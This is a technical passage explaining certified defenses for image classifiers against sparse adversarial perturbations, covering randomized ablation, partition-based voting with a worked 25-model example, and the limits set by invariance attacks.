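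The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 per entry made a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and both are ImageNet classes. The midpoint between the two pictures is 8/255 from each, the usual ℓ∞ limit. If both count as clean images of their classes, the midpoint has no determined label. Tramèr and colleagues also note that a simple distance measure is unlikely to fix this in general, because a distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would itself solve the classification problem.

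### Certifying a label by voting

A defender can also guarantee, without estimating x or δ, that a sparse attack did not change a classifier's label. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the image, classify what is left, repeat this for many random choices of pixels, and choose the most common label. They encode hidden pixels differently from black ones so that the network can tell them apart.

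An attack can influence a vote only if at least one changed pixel is visible. If the image has n pixels, of which m are visible each time, and the attacker changes t, the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(n − t, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m pixels out of n. The attack can therefore raise or lower the share of votes for any label by at most Δ. If the winner's share is above ½ + Δ, it still has a majority after any such attack.

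For digit images, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels visible. With eight changed pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so a label is safe if it has more than 88% of the votes. This method labelled about 97% of clean digits correctly and guaranteed the label of more than half of them against any change to eight pixels. At this setting, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a label against changes to more than 11 pixels, because Δ passes ½ at 12. Showing fewer pixels lowers Δ but also accuracy, which fell to about 32% with five visible pixels. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the defender estimates the vote shares from a random sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

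*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) removes the randomness by dividing the pixels among several small models. Each pixel belongs to only one model, so changing it can alter at most one vote. One altered vote narrows the lead by at most two, because the winner loses a vote and a rival may gain it. The attacker therefore cannot change the prediction by altering up to half as many pixels as the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, we subtract one from the lead before halving it.

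Suppose 25 models vote on a digit and ties go to the smaller digit.

| Votes altered | For 3 | For 5 | For 8 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 (wins the tie) |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

The lead is eight votes, so changing any four pixels cannot change the label. If 5 had led 3 by 15 votes to 7, four changes could have produced a tie, which 5 would have lost, so the guarantee would cover only three pixels.

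The defender can apply this rule to x'. If the vote on x' is safe against four changes and the attacker changed at most four pixels, the models would give the unseen clean image the same label. The label is then the same for every clean image that fits x', like the value of a robust function. The label may still be wrong, because the models can misclassify clean images too.

In the example, the three votes for 8 don't help the winner. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. This can extend the guarantee, as in a four-model illustration where it rises from zero changes to one. Their median guarantees are 12 pixels for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, while an improved version of random hiding gives 10 for both. Their guarantees also hold if the attacker changes the same pixels in every training image.

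Invariance attacks limit how much further such guarantees can go. Tramèr and colleagues report that their successful attacks changed a median of 25 pixels. If two digits with different labels are 25 pixels apart and a classifier labels both correctly, its guarantees for the two can add up to at most 24 pixels. If they were 12 and 13, some image between the digits would need both labels. In tests against known attacks, Levine and Feizi found that their method kept the right label, in the median case, for changes of up to 31 pixels, by which point a person might already see a different digit.

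Voting on subsets of pixels gives no protection against a dense attack, because every subset contains changed pixels. When the perturbation is bounded in ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, the corresponding method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the whole image and takes the most common label. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, a noisy copy of x' is nearly as likely to have come from x, so the perturbation can change each label's share of the vote only slightly.
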